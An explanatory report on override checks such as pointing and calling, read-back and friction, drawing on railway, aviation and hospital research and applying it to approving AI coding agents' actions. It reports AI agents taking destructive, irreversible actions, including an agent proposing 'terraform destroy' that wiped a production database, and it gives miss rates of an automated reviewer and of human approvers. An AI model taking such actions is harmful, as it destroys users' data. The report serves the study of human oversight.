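# Spoken checks, stated reasons and deliberate friction before people override AI safeguards

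## What an override check is and which errors it can catch

An override check is a step that a person must complete before letting an AI system carry out an action that a safeguard has held up, or before switching the safeguard off. A safeguard here is any mechanism that blocks, pauses or limits actions that look risky. The person may have to say the action aloud, type a reason for it, wait, or get a second person to agree. Railways, airlines, hospitals and armed forces have long used such steps because a hurried or misinformed person can approve something irreversible, and people who supervise AI systems can now make the same mistake.

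In this report, a person overrides the safeguard, and the AI system's action goes ahead. Research on AI oversight often uses "override" to mean a human overruling the AI system instead. For instance, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes error detection as spotting inadequate behaviour by an AI system and deciding whether to override the system.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands for its user. While tidying up a project, it might ask to run a command that would delete a database. This request is an approval prompt, and the user can allow the command, refuse it, or choose a setting that stops all further prompts.

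Something similar happened in early 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site of online courses and told the story in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was setting up a second site from a new laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys cloud infrastructure using a "state" file that lists what it manages. He had already turned off the permission prompts. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, and the agent began creating about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first.

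Meanwhile Grigorev brought the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's list now described the live site. The agent then said that deleting things one at a time was tedious and suggested running `terraform destroy` instead. Grigorev thought this made sense. The command deleted the production database and its automatic backups, which Amazon's cloud removes along with the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* also lists the network, the load balancers and the server cluster as lost. Amazon turned out to have kept a copy, but making it visible to him took 24 hours.

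### Allowing one action and switching the safeguard off

Grigorev made two decisions that a check might have caught. Agreeing to `terraform destroy` let one command through. Running the agent without prompts let every later command through, including the build of a hundred resources, which was under way while he was still puzzling over the number. An approval ends when the action is done, but a safeguard that someone has switched off stays off until someone switches it back on. In the meantime, it lets through actions that nobody could inspect in advance because nobody had proposed them at the time of the decision.

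Software tends to offer approval of a single action alongside an option to relax later checks. Some prompts in Claude Code offer "don't ask again" next to a one-time approval, though only when the prompt can display everything that option would allow. A prompt for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can also offer a single choice that approves the command and switches the session to "auto mode", where a second model reviews most actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all checks. The first time a user starts an interactive session with it enabled, a warning asks them to accept responsibility. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program then saves the answer and later sessions skip the warning. Users may therefore face a check only once for the decision with the widest effect, even though they can face one every time for minor commands. Some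 users accept fewer checks knowingly. Fortune (2026) reports that some coders let agents decide more on their own partly because it saves time.

### Four kinds of error

Whether a check would have helped Grigorev depends on what kind of error he made. The usual terms come from industrial safety. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes unintentional errors from deliberate violations.

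A slip is an action that departs from the plan, such as operating the switch next to the one intended. A lapse is a failure of memory. HSE's example is a tanker driver who stopped to answer a telephone, then drove away with the hose still attached. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. One operator expected a tank to take about thirty minutes to fill, so he or she ignored the high-level alarms when they sounded sooner. The inlet pipe was wider than before, and the tank overflowed. A violation is deliberately breaking a rule, usually to get the work done and rarely out of malice. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish on time if they followed every rule.

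All four can occur at an approval prompt. A user can press "yes" when they mean "no", or forget to turn the prompts back on after a demonstration. A user can mistake a live database for a test copy. A user can also start the agent in its unrestricted mode even though their employer forbids it.

Grigorev's error was mainly a mistake, because he believed that `terraform destroy` would reach only the new resources. It was also partly a lapse, since he did not check what the agent had unpacked. HSE warns that some failures fit no single category. Running without prompts was not a violation, because he worked alone and had no rule against it. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance, describes a closer industrial parallel. A tanker driver expects to load 4,500 litres, but the overfill protection stops the flow at 3,400. Because he looked at the sight glasses beforehand,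 he may conclude that the probe is faulty and override the protection without looking again.

The table lists the errors each check could plausibly catch. It is based on reasoning about how the checks work, and later evidence may well correct it.

| Check | Slip | Lapse | Mistake | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the action aloud | Yes, if the person reads the target's name off the screen | Only if the script includes the forgotten step | Seldom: the person says the wrong belief with confidence | No |
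| Stating a reason | Often, since nobody types a sentence by accident | If the form asks about the step | Sometimes, when writing exposes a gap or someone reads the reason | Deters some, because it leaves a record |
| Delay | Yes, if the person can still cancel | Sometimes | Little, unless new information arrives | No, and it may provoke some |
| Second person | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that person has other information | Yes, unless the colleague does the same |

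Safety regulators also match remedies to errors. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), recommends independent cross-checks, checklists and enough time to prevent slips and lapses; decision aids and drills to prevent mistakes; and more supervision to prevent violations, along with removing the reasons to cut corners. Friction, meaning deliberate time or effort before an action can go through, can become one of those reasons. HSE lists software that seems unduly slow and frequent false alarms among the design features that increase violations. A delay that prevents slips can therefore also lead users to disable the prompts.

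Most of the checks in the table look weak when applied to Grigorev's case. If asked for a reason, he could have written "removing the duplicates from this morning". He would have believed this, but it was wrong. A thirty-second wait would have given him no new information. A spoken check might have worked, but only if he had to read out the names of the resources that Terraform was about to destroy, because the list would have contradicted his belief. A colleague might have asked which state file was in the folder. Both of these last two checks bring in a fact that the approver does not already have in mind.

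### Catch rate, false refusal rate and base rate

Judging any such check takes three numbers. The base rate is the share of all prompts that are dangerous. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check stops. The false refusal rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly stops. Write them *b*, *c* and *f*. The share of prompts on which the person decides correctly is then

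accuracy = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*).

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts and 2 of them are dangerous, so *b* is 0.2%. A person who approves everything has a catch rate of zero and a false refusal rate of zero. They are right 99.8% of the time but stop neither dangerous command. A second reviewer catches one of the two dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 1% of the safe ones, about ten. Their accuracy is lower, at 98.9%, even though they stopped a dangerous command that the first person approved.

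Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it counts a needless refusal and a lost database as equal errors. If a missed deletion takes roughly 24 hours to repair, a false refusal wastes about a minute and reading a prompt takes about five seconds, then approving everything leads to 48 hours of repair work per thousand prompts. The second reviewer reduces the total to about 25.5 hours, including reading time. But if the 2 dangerous commands are among 100,000 prompts, the same reviewer spends roughly 155 hours on reading and needless refusals to save 24 hours of repair work. The case for checking every action therefore depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous commands, as does the case for reserving the most time-consuming checks for the kinds of action where danger is concentrated.

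A catch rate also means little without the rate at which the check stops acceptable actions. Someone who refuses every prompt catches 100% of the dangerous ones, and someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random catches, on average, 3% of the dangerous ones. A check is useful only to the extent that it stops dangerous actions more often than acceptable ones, and improving one rate usually worsens the other.

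Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a trade-off between missed dangerous actions and wrongful blocks in an automated reviewer. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions (the false-negative rate, or one minus the catch rate) and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones (the false-positive rate, or false refusal rate). A slower second stage, which re-examined whatever the filter had flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 998 acceptable actions, that reduces interruptions from about 85 to 4. The miss rates are less certain because they come from only 52 real cases.

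Approval statistics can't substitute for these rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That is likely, but a flawless reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the agent's proposals were bad. To measure the catch rate, experimenters need commands they know are dangerous. When Anthropic planted one in each session of a study, people stopped 13.6% of them.

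### Automation bias and the borrowed practices

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, may partly explain such a low figure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported failures between people and AI agents, cites older research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the scrutiny the check was meant to provide. Automation bias differs from habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, though a stream of approval prompts can contribute to both.

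It is hard to argue people out of the bias because it starts from a sound guess. If 998 proposals in 1,000 are fine, the next one is almost certainly fine. The error is relying on that average instead of examining the proposal. Grigorev was not especially deferential to the agent. He rejected its good advice to set up the new site as a separate Terraform project, then accepted a bad suggestion later. An approver who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones adds little beyond someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

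The checks that might counter this come mostly from older trades. Japanese railway workers point at a signal and call out its state. Pilots repeat a controller's instruction so the controller can correct any errors, and they work through checklists in which one crew member names an item and another answers. Hospital software prompts doctors for a reason when they dismiss a drug warning.

Approving an agent's actions differs from these settings in ways that affect what will carry over. One is volume, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day for each developer, often in the middle of other work. Another is speed, because an action can be over before anyone reacts. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes one such case. A check therefore has to happen before the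 command runs.

The content is also unfamiliar to the approver, which changes the errors to expect. According to HSE, slips and lapses happen in familiar tasks that people do without much thought, while mistakes happen in situations that are new to them or that they misread. Calling out a signal helps protect a driver from a slip in a task the driver knows well. An approver is given a command that someone else wrote, from a source that is usually right, so the most likely error is a mistake. Spoken checks and delays seem weakest against mistakes.

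## Pointing and calling: how speech and gesture change attention

In pointing and calling, a worker points at an object and says its name or state aloud before acting on it. *Point it, call it, get it right*, from Flight Safety Australia, describes a Japanese train driver who checks the speed by pointing at the speedometer and saying "speed check, 80". The error reduction of almost 85% that articles about the practice often quote comes from an experiment and applies to a narrow kind of error.

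### What the worker does

MHLW, Japan's labour ministry, describes the full pointing-and-calling procedure in a safety guide for care facilities. The worker looks at the object, left hand on hip, then stretches out the right arm, points with the index finger and says the object's name. The worker then raises the right hand beside the ear and pauses to consider whether the object is in the right state. If it is, the worker swings the arm down towards the object and calls "Yoshi!" ("good"). An onlooker can see the arm and hear the calls, but cannot tell whether the worker thought about anything during the pause, when the judgement has to happen.

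Conductors have their own calls. The Japan Times (2008) describes some from one Tokyo line. After the train stops, the conductor calls "ten-car stop position, OK" before opening the doors. Just before ringing the door-closing bell, the conductor calls the state of the repeater, a signal that copies the one the driver sees at the front.

In *Pointing and Calling*, an article on Nippon.com, a former conductor admits first thinking that the practice was just for show. Soon after starting to work alone, the conductor skipped the call for the departure time and gave the signal to leave a minute early. The call might have prevented the error, but in this case the driver, who also had a timetable, noticed it and waited.

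Railway crews called out signals before they began pointing at them. According to one story, which The Japan Times treats with some caution, the calls began in the early 1900s with Yasoichi Hori, a steam-engine driver who was losing his sight. Afraid of running past a signal, he called out what he saw to his fireman, who confirmed it by calling back. A railway manual included the practice by 1913. Crews added pointing in the later 1920s, and Japanese National Railways wrote it into its regulations in 1970. From the 1980s the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association taught the method to other industries. A driver alone in a modern cab has nobody to contradict a mistaken call, as Hori's fireman could.

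New York's subway adopted the pointing but not the calling in 1996, after its chief transportation officer saw the method on a business trip to Japan. Conductors point at a black-and-white "zebra board" fixed on the platform to confirm that the train has stopped in the right place, according to *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things*, an Atlas Obscura article. Mental Floss reports that the boards date from around the First World War, so they were already in place when conductors were first required to point at them in 1996.

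A spokeswoman for the transit authority said that the number of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57% within two years. This is the operator's own before-and-after figure, and the press accounts don't include the underlying counts. The rule also followed a run of incidents in which doors had opened in the tunnel, and incident numbers tend to fall after such a run even if nobody changes anything. The New York version still has one clear advantage, because a conductor can point at the board only if it is outside the window, but could say "stop position, OK" wherever the train is.

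### Where the 85% comes from

The figure comes from a 1994 experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, which Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) published as *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. Volunteers did a simple button-pressing task in four ways, and the researchers counted wrong presses. MHLW's guide reproduces all four results.

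| Condition | Wrong presses per 100 | Change from no check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2.38 | |
| Calling only | 1.0 | 58% fewer |
| Pointing only | 0.75 | 68% fewer |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 | 84% fewer |

Retellings usually leave out the two middle rows, which are more informative. Calling alone left 42% of the errors and pointing alone left 32%. If the two worked independently, doing both would leave 42% of 32%, or about 0.32 wrong presses per 100. The observed 0.38 is close to that. The data are therefore consistent with two separate aids, and there is no sign that combining them adds anything beyond their separate effects.

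Pointing reduced errors more than calling did, but only by one press in 400. Neither the ministry's chart nor the news reports give the number of volunteers or presses, so that gap deserves little weight. The drop from 2.38 to 0.38 is much larger, and enough later experiments found a change in the same direction that some real effect is likely.

Someone who presses the wrong button in a simple task usually knows which button was right, so these errors are slips. The experiment shows that gesture and speech can prevent slips among volunteers who have just learned the method and know that someone is watching. It can't show whether the method helps someone who has misunderstood what the button does, because the task leaves hardly any room for misunderstanding.

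### Four explanations and the evidence for them

*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) lists four explanations for the effect. Pointing may direct attention to the object. Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together may make the check more reliable than looking alone. Speaking and moving may keep the worker alert. The gesture also takes time, which may stop people from acting in haste. Haga wrote that only the last explanation had supporting data so far, from reaction times in the railway institute's experiment.

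To test the idea about attention, Haga sat 20 students in front of a large screen and tracked their eyes. The screen showed a row of seven empty frames. A cross appeared in the middle frame, then a triangle or a square in one of the outer frames for three quarters of a second, then another shape in the middle. The students clicked a mouse if the two shapes matched. Half pointed at every item as it appeared, and the other half kept still. Haga let no one speak, so the experiment tested only pointing.

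The students who pointed looked straight at the outer shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others. Their eyes also stayed on it longer, for 0.45 seconds instead of 0.37, and landed nearer to it when they fell short. With pointing, 97% of answers were correct, compared with 98% without. Haga had made the task easy enough to do without looking carefully, and so expected no improvement in accuracy.

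On the sixtieth and last trial, the outer triangle unexpectedly had a gap at its tip. Haga had predicted that more of the pointing group would notice. Three of the ten did, compared with two of the ten who kept still. The groups were too small to prove that pointing makes no difference. Even seven against two would have missed the usual threshold for significance on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. But the pointing group's result is informative without any comparison, because seven of the ten missed the gap even though their eyes reached the target in nearly every trial. Their task was to tell triangles from squares, which they could do without noticing the gap.

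*Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016) used a more practical task. Japanese health workers customarily point at drugs and prescriptions when they prepare medicines. Sixteen participants looked at four drug names at a time and decided, as fast and as accurately as they could, whether a particular drug was among them. When they pointed, their eyes rested on each name more often and for longer. But pointing reduced errors only when the display held exactly one name similar to the target. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that pointing helps where errors are already fairly common. That is plausible, since a longer look can only help someone who would otherwise have looked too briefly, but a gain in one condition among 16 people may also be due to chance.

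Delay may not be the whole explanation. In *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* (2013), Shinohara and colleagues asked 20 people to make a two-way decision about a pair of digits, using one of three rules. A cue just before each pair told them which rule to apply. When the rule could change from one trial to the next, people answered faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. Their accuracy stayed the same, and they did not find the work more demanding. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that the gesture helps people recall the right rule.

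The faster answers suggest that pointing and calling does more than slow people down, but the gesture came before the digits, so it may have given people a moment to get ready. The experiment therefore gives a reason to call out a signal that tells the operator which of several known procedures to follow, but no evidence that the operator will then make fewer errors.

Pointing and calling seems to help even when people are in a hurry. In an Osaka University thesis, *The influence of time pressure on the effect of pointing and calling*, Kajita (2017) found that people under time pressure still made fewer errors in a matching task when they pointed and called. Part of the task involved searching for items, though, and Kajita acknowledges that pointing may have made this easier. The benefit may simply have come from using a finger to keep their place.

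The call could also help people remember an instruction. Takahashi and Haga (2003), in *The effect of pointing and calling on memory performance*, showed 16 students an instruction for four seconds. It gave, for example, a motor's name, its model number and a speed of 1954 revolutions per minute. After a distracting task of 1 or 30 seconds, the students had to find that motor among 16 entries that differed only in model number, then enter the speed.

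Takahashi and Haga found that pointing at the instruction and reading it aloud reduced errors in the number that students had to type, but not in their choice of device. This is discouraging for people who approve commands, because confusing two nearly identical targets, such as a live database and its test copy, is the more dangerous error. Some students' comments suggested that the procedure had interfered with memorising. Kajita found no memory benefit.

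The evidence that pointing and calling makes people more alert is thin. In the thesis *The effect of pointing and calling on drivers*, Kishi (2015) refers to earlier blood-flow measurements that suggested more activity in the frontal lobe and the visual cortex during pointing and calling, but adds that researchers had no settled way of analysing such measurements. Even a clear result would not show that the check is any better, because a person who is moving and talking will presumably show more brain activity than one who is sitting still.

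Researchers at the railway institute have since extended the list to five functions. In *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) report that they validated all five, including the effect on gaze and the strengthening of memory, in five experiments. The institute had already built training software around the same functions. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012) evaluated it in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* and found that train crews were more convinced of the method after the training than before. Conviction may help crews keep using the method, but the evaluation compared their own ratings, which can rise without any change in the number of errors.

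### Nurses who spoke aloud

A simulation in Toronto comes closer to the approver's situation, because some tasks required people to spot someone else's error. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) built a mock chemotherapy unit with manikins, actors and recorded ward noise. Eighteen nurses did a series of tasks there, with and without interruptions. About two months later, 19 nurses did the tasks with interruptions after half an hour of training in several new safety measures.

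In one study, 7 of 18 nurses (39%) who were interrupted in the original set-up made an error in programming an infusion pump or starting the infusion. With new measures in place, 1 of 19 (5%) did. Nurses in the second group were supposed to say the settings aloud as they entered them, for example a volume of 250 mL at a rate of 500 mL an hour. They also worked inside a marked no-interruption zone, under a light that came on when someone stood at the pump, with reminder signs on the equipment. Because the measures were used together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to speech. Observers found that nurses programming pumps spoke aloud on only 53% of the occasions when they should have.

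Speaking aloud was the only new measure for checking a patient's identity. The nurse had to compare the name on a drug label with the name on the patient's armband, saying the patient's name, date of birth and record number aloud. Prakash and colleagues planted a mismatch between similar names, such as Pamela Chan and Patricia Chan. Twelve of 18 nurses (67%) caught it without the spoken check, and 13 of 19 (68%) caught it with the check.

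The nurses told to speak did so on 74% of the occasions when they should have, so the study tested the instruction to speak more than speech itself. It also had fewer than 20 nurses in each group and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it is a better guide to approval prompts than the railway experiment, because the nurses had to notice that something was wrong with material that was nearly always right. A third of the nurses in each group missed the problem.

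Prakash and colleagues' explanation is that programming a pump in a busy ward is unpredictable work, whereas comparing a label with an armband is mechanical and the answer is almost always "yes". They think that such a task encourages habituation, complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. A nurse who expects to read "Patricia" can say "Patricia" while looking at "Pamela". They recommend machines, such as bar-code scanners, for these comparisons. They also suspect that speaking aloud helps mainly by discouraging colleagues from interrupting. Their experiment could not test this, because the actors interrupted on schedule whatever the nurse was saying.

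### Calls on a real production line

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, but workers have to keep up a check for years. In *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, Sudo and Kiyohara (2020) studied workers at a pharmaceutical factory in Fukushima who point and call when they add ingredients to a tank, read a meter, or check that nobody is in the way of a hydraulic lid. Thirty of them worked as usual for ten days and then, after a five-day gap, worked for ten days with three times as many calls. At the end of each shift, they rated their tiredness on a 100-point scale.

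Mental fatigue rose from 45.3 to 49.2 points, eye fatigue from 43.0 to 45.9 and arm fatigue from 36.9 to 39.3. Mouth and leg fatigue did not change significantly. The increases are small, and everyone made the extra calls in the second period, so a busier or gloomier fortnight could have contributed. But they suggest that even a three-second check adds to fatigue when people repeat it all day.

No errors occurred in either period, but this is almost no evidence of whether the extra calls helped. The site normally reports one or two accidents, five or six incidents and about ten near misses a year. Assuming about 240 working days a year, that rate gives an expected 1.4 events in the 20 days of the study and roughly a one-in-four chance of none. Sudo and Kiyohara make the same point about their short observation period. In their experience, many workplaces add calls without removing any. They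 recommend limiting the number of calls by dropping a lower-priority one when adding a new one.

Workers may also skip the calls. For *Pointing and calling on construction sites*, another Osaka University thesis, Hamaguchi (2021) watched a building site in Osaka from 9:30 to 3:00, with a break for lunch. The work included 70 tasks that warranted pointing and calling, but Hamaguchi did not see it once. This was one site on one day, but it was in Japan, where the practice is most familiar. People may also drop steps over time while still appearing to follow the routine.

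### What carries over to a screen

None of these experiments involved a person approving an AI agent's command, so they apply to approval prompts only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for where people look and for how long. A user who points at the target's name in the prompt and reads it aloud will very probably look at it, and for slightly longer. That could prevent a mistake by someone who was about to press "yes" after glancing at the first line, but who would have recognised the live database at once if they had seen its name.

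Looking at a command does not show what it will do. Grigorev could have pointed at `terraform destroy`, read it out correctly and called "Yoshi!" in good faith, because the command looks the same whether the state file lists a few duplicates or an entire live site. He would have been checking the part that was in order, as Haga's students did with the broken triangle.

What people call out therefore matters more than the act of speaking or pointing. New York's board is a good choice because it is out of sight when the train is in the wrong place. The nearest equivalent on a screen is a list of what the command will destroy. The software would have to generate this list from the real system, because an agent's own summary could repeat the agent's misunderstanding, which the user would then read aloud.

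Even if users recognised every dangerous command and erred only by pressing the wrong key, calling at every prompt would take more time than it saved. In the earlier example, 2 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a missed one takes 24 hours to repair and a needless refusal wastes a minute. If a call takes five seconds and works as well as it did in the railway laboratory, calling would save one database in every 25,000 prompts and avoid about 500 needless refusals. That would save about 32 hours, but the calls would take about 35. If users called only for a class of commands in which 2 in 100 are dangerous, saving one database would take 2,500 prompts and about three and a half hours of calling.

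These calculations overstate the method's benefit because they assume the user always recognises danger. People in Anthropic's study let most of the planted commands through, which slips at a rate of two or three per hundred cannot explain. Some of those users probably never read the command, and pointing and calling might have made them look. Others may have read it and thought it was safe, and they would have said it aloud just as confidently.

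## Read-back: repeating an instruction so that errors can be corrected

In read-back, the person who receives an instruction repeats it to the person who gave it, who knows what the instruction was and can correct a mishearing. A train driver who calls out signals alone in a cab has no second person to correct a wrong call.

### The loop and where it breaks

When a controller tells a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude and gives the aircraft's call sign. The controller compares this with the original instruction, then confirms or corrects it. RailSafe's *Comms Sense* (2026), an Australian rail bulletin, advises workers to repeat a safety-critical instruction and then wait for the sender's confirmation. Air traffic controllers often don't reply to a correct read-back, so a pilot who hears nothing cannot tell whether the controller checked it or missed it.

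Read-back can fail if the sender gives the wrong instruction, because an accurate repetition preserves the error. It can also fail if the receiver answers only "roger", or if the wrong person answers. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed about 50 hours of radio traffic from five of the busiest American approach-control facilities, which handle aircraft near large airports. They found four cases in which a pilot accepted an instruction meant for another aircraft. In one case, the instruction was to change radio frequency, and the pilot switched before the controller could correct the mistake.

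The most important failure comes when the receiver repeats the instruction wrongly and the sender does not notice. Aviation researchers call the receiver's mistake a read-back error and the sender's a hear-back error. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that nobody then knows what the pilot will do. The pilot may have understood the instruction and misspoken, or may be about to carry out the wrong one.

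Repeating an instruction does not seem to help much unless the sender checks the repetition against the original, and it may even do harm. *Comprehension of Navigation Directions* (Healy and Schneider, 2000) reports an experiment in which 48 students moved through a stack of grids on a computer screen by following commands such as "turn left two squares". Half of them repeated each message aloud before following it, and nobody checked what they said. On messages of three or more commands, they were less accurate than the students who stayed silent. The researchers think that speaking interfered with their memory of the instructions.

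The harm was greater when students read the messages than when they heard them. Approval prompts are also read, but they stay on the screen, whereas the students' messages disappeared after a few seconds, so memory should matter less for prompts. The experiment mainly suggests that the benefit of read-back comes from the person listening.

### Repeating the words or checking the meaning

Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, which ran the button-pressing experiment on pointing and calling, has also tested spoken instructions. *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk* (Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues, 2019) compared talk-back, in which the receiver repeats the message, with confirmation talk, in which the receiver checks what it means, for instance by asking a question or putting it more precisely. Each method halved the rate of communication errors. The conference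 abstract reporting this result does not give the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how many errors remained.

The two methods probably catch different errors. If a dispatcher says "seven o'clock" and means the evening, a driver can show that he or she understood this by asking "19:00?" but not by repeating "seven o'clock".

Takayasu, Shimazaki and Ishida (2017), in *Communication errors of railroad company employees caused by the mutual operation service*, studied Japanese railways where trains run from one company's tracks onto another's and the companies have different terms for the same thing. In a simulation, employees gave more correct answers after a confirmation conversation than after plain repetition. This makes sense because two people can repeat an unfamiliar term to each other correctly and still disagree about what it means.

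### How often controllers notice a wrong read-back

Air traffic control has the best field data because facilities record the radio. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic from June 2016, mostly with aircraft flying between airports. Controllers gave 1,169 instructions, and pilots read back nine of them incorrectly. Eight of the errors involved radio frequencies. Controllers corrected seven of the nine errors and missed the other two.

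The table sets these figures beside those of Prinzo and colleagues and the older results that Lennertz and Chen cite.

| Recordings | Wrong read-backs | Share left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Control towers, 1990s | 1% or less | About 40% |
| Traffic between airports, 1993 study | 0.76% | 11% |
| Kansas City, 2016 | 0.77% | 22% (2 of 9) |
| Busy approach and departure control, 2003–04, including omissions | 6.2% | 92% (665 of 723) |
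| The same recordings, substituted numbers only | About 1.1% | 70% (90 of 128) |

Most of the 92% comes from strict scoring. Prinzo and colleagues counted a read-back as faulty if the pilot left out any part of the instruction, such as a digit or the word "heading". Nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions, and controllers corrected fewer than 2% of those. Many of the omissions were probably harmless, since a controller who hears "eighty on the speed" can usually tell which speed the pilot means. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), the same team studied traffic between airports and classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty, but only 4% contained a substitution or transposition.

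The difference in the last row of the table is harder to dismiss. When a pilot said a wrong number, controllers in the recordings Prinzo's team studied corrected it only 38 times out of 128 (30%), while those in Kansas City corrected seven of nine. Nine errors are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is too wide to be mainly due to chance. One likely reason is workload, because Prinzo's team chose the busiest periods. A controller in a rush may already be thinking about the next instruction while the pilot repeats the last one. Controllers may also have let some errors go because they could watch the aircraft's altitude and track on a display.

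Pilots also make more read-back errors when a message covers more topics, such as heading or speed. In the 2003–04 recordings, they made errors in reading back about 4% of messages on one topic and 26% of messages on four. The later report recommends at most three topics per transmission.

Few uncorrected read-back errors lead to an accident or even a near miss. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 uncorrected errors. But they assume one read-back error an hour on each of two frequencies at 500 towers, day and night for six years. Errors are surely less frequent on quiet nights, so the risk from each one is probably higher than they calculate. It would still be small, because pilots and controllers have other ways to notice that something is wrong.

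Chen and colleagues propose that speech-recognition software also compare the read-back with the instruction and alert the controller to a mismatch. It is difficult to decide what should count as a mismatch. In 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport, they found pilots changing the order of an instruction or omitting a turn that was obvious from the route, and controllers rightly accepted these read-backs. Software that flagged every difference would have a high false refusal rate.

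### Hospitals and navies

American hospitals borrowed the loop for orders and test results given by telephone. Under a national safety goal described in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the receiver writes down the complete order, reads it back and gets confirmation from the person who gave it. The practice is far from universal. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, found that only 9 of the 38 that telephoned critical results had a read-back policy.

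*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports on 822 calls in which laboratory staff at three American health care organisations asked the people they telephoned to repeat the results. The staff detected and corrected 29 errors, or 3.5%. The error rate was higher in calls to physicians, with 6 errors in 95 calls. Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found.

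That is a small effort if the error could have led to the wrong treatment. But the 29 errors are only those the laboratory staff noticed. If they missed wrong read-backs as often as busy controllers do, there were many more. The count also doesn't show how many of the 29 would have harmed a patient, since a doctor might have questioned an odd result anyway.

In *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012) surveyed staff at a public hospital in Denver. Of the 92 who replied, 84% agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce communication errors and improve safety, and 62% saw lack of time as a significant barrier. The survey did not measure errors. The respondents may be right, but they would probably have given similar answers about a method that did not work. About half of the 180 people invited did not reply, and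 they may have been less keen on read-backs.

Navies use repeat-backs for orders that someone must carry out at once. On a ship's bridge, the helmsman repeats a rudder order, turns the wheel and then reports that the rudder has reached the ordered angle. The final report can catch a failure that Prabhakar and colleagues list in aviation, where a pilot reads an instruction back correctly and then does something else. They also quote Eddie Hoover, who wrote in a surgical journal in 2007 that navies had shown for ages that reading back orders "improves efficiency, promotes safety, and saves lives". Hoover's remark includes no error counts. Long use in a dangerous trade is some evidence that a practice is workable, but it doesn't show how many errors the practice prevents.

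### A correct read-back of a wrong instruction

Read-back catches misheard instructions but not mistakes in the instructions themselves. If a controller gives the wrong frequency, a pilot who repeats it accurately will still end up on it. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier review of incident reports from Kansas City, many of them about aircraft that had lost radio contact. The causes cited for lost contact included controllers failing to give a new frequency (22%) or giving the wrong one (14%), and pilot errors such as misunderstanding the frequency or dialling it wrongly (13%).

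These shares do not show that controllers make more errors than pilots, because incident reports leave out the many pilot mishearings that read-back corrects before they can cause an incident.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a case in which staff took the drug Zosyn from a night cabinet after the pharmacy had closed and gave a patient two doses. The next day a pharmacist pointed out that Zosyn was derived from penicillin, and the staff stopped giving it, presumably because of an allergy. The patient came to no harm. If a doctor had ordered the drug by telephone, a nurse could have read the order back correctly and still lacked the pharmacist's knowledge of what it contained.

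### Restating a request to an AI agent

The studies above had people at both ends of the loop, so what follows is inferred from how the loop works. Suppose a user types "clear out the old customer accounts" to an AI agent. She means accounts closed more than seven years ago, but the agent takes her to mean all accounts opened before 2020.

An agent can misunderstand a request even when it has received every letter correctly, so repeating the user's words would not reveal the error. The agent has to restate the request in more specific terms, as in confirmation talk: "I will permanently delete the 41,200 accounts opened before 2020." The user must then compare this with what she meant to catch the misunderstanding.

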